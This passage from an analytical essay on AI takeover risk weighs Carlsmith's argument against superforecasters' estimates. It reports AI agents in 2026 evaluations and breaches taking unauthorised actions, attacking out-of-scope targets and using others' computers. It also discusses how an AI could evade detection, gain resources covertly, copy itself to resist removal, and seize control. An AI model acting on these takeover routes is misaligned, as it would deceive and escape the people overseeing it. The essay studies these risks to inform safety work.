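A lack of observed power-seeking in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because more capable systems get caught less often. Carlsmith adds that understanding why power is useful may be closely related to understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which AI systems seek power clumsily and in plain view could be short.

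Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to describe what is at stake. They define a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula is shorthand and can't produce a measurement. They add that a widening gap needn't be dangerous if safeguards have a margin, and that a constant gap might already be unsafe. OpenAI's repairs raised the second quantity. On 20 September, however, its monitors worked within minutes but its shutdown took two hours, so detection alone is weak evidence of how much control a company has.

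### Tests of hacking, biology and persuasion

The next link, disempowerment, depends partly on what AI systems can do to people trying to stop them. Researchers have tested several of the relevant abilities.

In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later ran simulated network attacks with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off throughout.

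A more than fourfold increase from one model to the next is striking. But the test shows what a model will do in a simulation without some of its usual restraints, and a real attacker would face defenders who notice the attack, disconnect machines and call the police. Defenders will also have AI. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack and repair the damage, because it couldn't rely on an American one. AI did help the defence, which gives Aschenbrenner some support, but the case also shows that rules meant to stop attackers can leave defenders without tools.

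The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though it is older. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from AI models of mid-2025, and there was no significant difference between the groups. However, if the groups were equal in size, a trial this small would probably fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20%. The models have also improved since. The trial studied people using AI, so it bears more directly on deliberate misuse than on an AI that seeks power for itself.

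AI has done best against experts at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI that needed human helpers could use this ability to recruit them. But persuading someone to give to charity is much easier than persuading an official to hand over control of a power grid, particularly if the official knows that the request comes from an AI and that AI recently caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

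That last condition is the main reason none of these tests measures the disempowerment link. Carlsmith's 40% is conditional on misaligned AI having already done enormous damage. By then people would be frightened and have better defences than today, but the AI systems would also be much more capable. The tests measure one ability at a time, against today's defences or none. Sienicki and Sienicki's warning against mistaking exceptional performance on a cognitive task for evidence of a complete path to extinction applies here. These results are useful for ruling out the claim that AI lacks the basic abilities, but they can't show whether AI or people would win.

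### Whether intelligence is enough

Soares's confidence in microscopic machines and Bentham's Bulldog's doubts about von Neumann both depend mainly on how hard it is to turn intelligence into control of physical things.

Intelligence alone may not enable an AI to cause an existential catastrophe, because the AI would also need laboratories and factories. A factory for advanced computer chips, for example, costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith adds that a system could be better than the best individual workers without being better than the best human organisations equipped with the best technology. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe by itself include capability, access to outside systems and persistence, which even a very intelligent AI lacks if people can unplug it.

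The reply is that an AI could buy or steal what it lacked. It could also gain power openly by selling products and services that people want. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no bodies, no money and no official access to the internet. They used OpenAI's computers to organise themselves, and then used computers belonging to someone else.

But OpenAI could turn those computers off. The attack shows that software can gain access without physical resources of its own, but not that it can keep that access once the owners object. To keep it, an AI would need either machines that people can't reach or people who keep helping it.

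Someone who assembles equipment for a company they have never visited might be working for an AI without knowing it, and so might the company's director. So I think the important question is how long an AI would have to depend on people, and whether it could stay hidden or popular for that long. If a takeover took 100 separate secret operations, each with a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the AI would have only a 37% chance of completing all of them undetected. With a 99.9% chance each time, it would have a 90% chance. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the operations are independent, but the example shows why sceptics and pessimists can agree about an AI's intelligence and still expect opposite outcomes if they differ slightly on how likely each operation is to be noticed.

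The breaches of 2026 are discouraging on this point. Anthropic didn't discover attacks dating back to April until late July, and it found the one from January in August. Those models believed they were doing what their testers wanted, so they presumably had little reason to hide. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. But nobody was watching closely in April, and companies that have since been sued, investigated and embarrassed will probably watch more carefully.

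Physical dependence also protects people only while it lasts, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build robots that can repair power lines.

### Whether control could be lost for good

People ended every incident described here, usually within days of discovering it. None of these incidents is direct evidence about whether a loss of control could be permanent, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like before a permanent loss happened.

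Carlsmith also considers partial failures, in which people can't remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, or could remove it only by causing unacceptable harm, such as by shutting down the internet. They might then bargain with it and share power, or confine it to a limited area. He thinks this situation would already be dire. A system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and it would have time to look for opportunities.

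Someone more hopeful could say that people have often lived for a long time beside powers they couldn't defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that people in such cases haven't permanently lost their influence if they still have the right to make decisions, alternatives to the systems they rely on, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The same test applies to gradual disempowerment.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

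Carlsmith put the probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, while the superforecasters' median was 40%. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how an AI that took control would treat people and whether it would build something worthwhile with the resources it gained. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful than Carlsmith on both points.

But people could agree on all of that and still give very different numbers, because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Better forecasting can't settle that disagreement. For example, they might all expect that after disempowerment there is a 50% chance that AI systems fill the world with things of no value and people die out, a 30% chance that people live long and comfortable lives but decide nothing important, and a 20% chance that people dwindle away and the AI systems go on to lead rich and happy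 lives of their own. Someone who thinks humanity must govern itself would call all three outcomes catastrophes and answer 100%. Someone who cares only about whether people live well would answer 70%. Someone who values good lives equally, whoever lives them, would answer 50%.

The definition of an existential catastrophe adds to the confusion. Carlsmith loosely follows Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create, so the happy AI systems of the third future might count as part of it. He also leaves open how to measure potential. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a world under AI rule might keep all its potential, because its rulers could choose to create something wonderful. Carlsmith objects that such a future may be "open" only in the sense that he is free to jump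 out of a window. He prefers to ask which futures could realistically happen. A superforecaster who measured potential by the best possible future could reasonably give a low probability of catastrophe without being optimistic about AI.

Carlsmith doesn't think people have a deep right to rule over the systems they build. He says sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern and might eventually have just claims to political rights. He objects to losing control by accident, before people understand what they are giving up and what they owe to the minds they have made. Someone could share that objection but doubt that an accidental loss of control would ruin the future. They would then call it a serious wrong but not an existential catastrophe, and their answer would be well below 95%.

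This link affects the total less than the argument about it might suggest. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their medians would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. Readers who would object to permanent disempowerment whatever followed can leave out this last link. Carlsmith's original estimate is then 5.4% and the superforecasters' is about 0.5%, a tenfold difference that comes from disagreement about what will happen.
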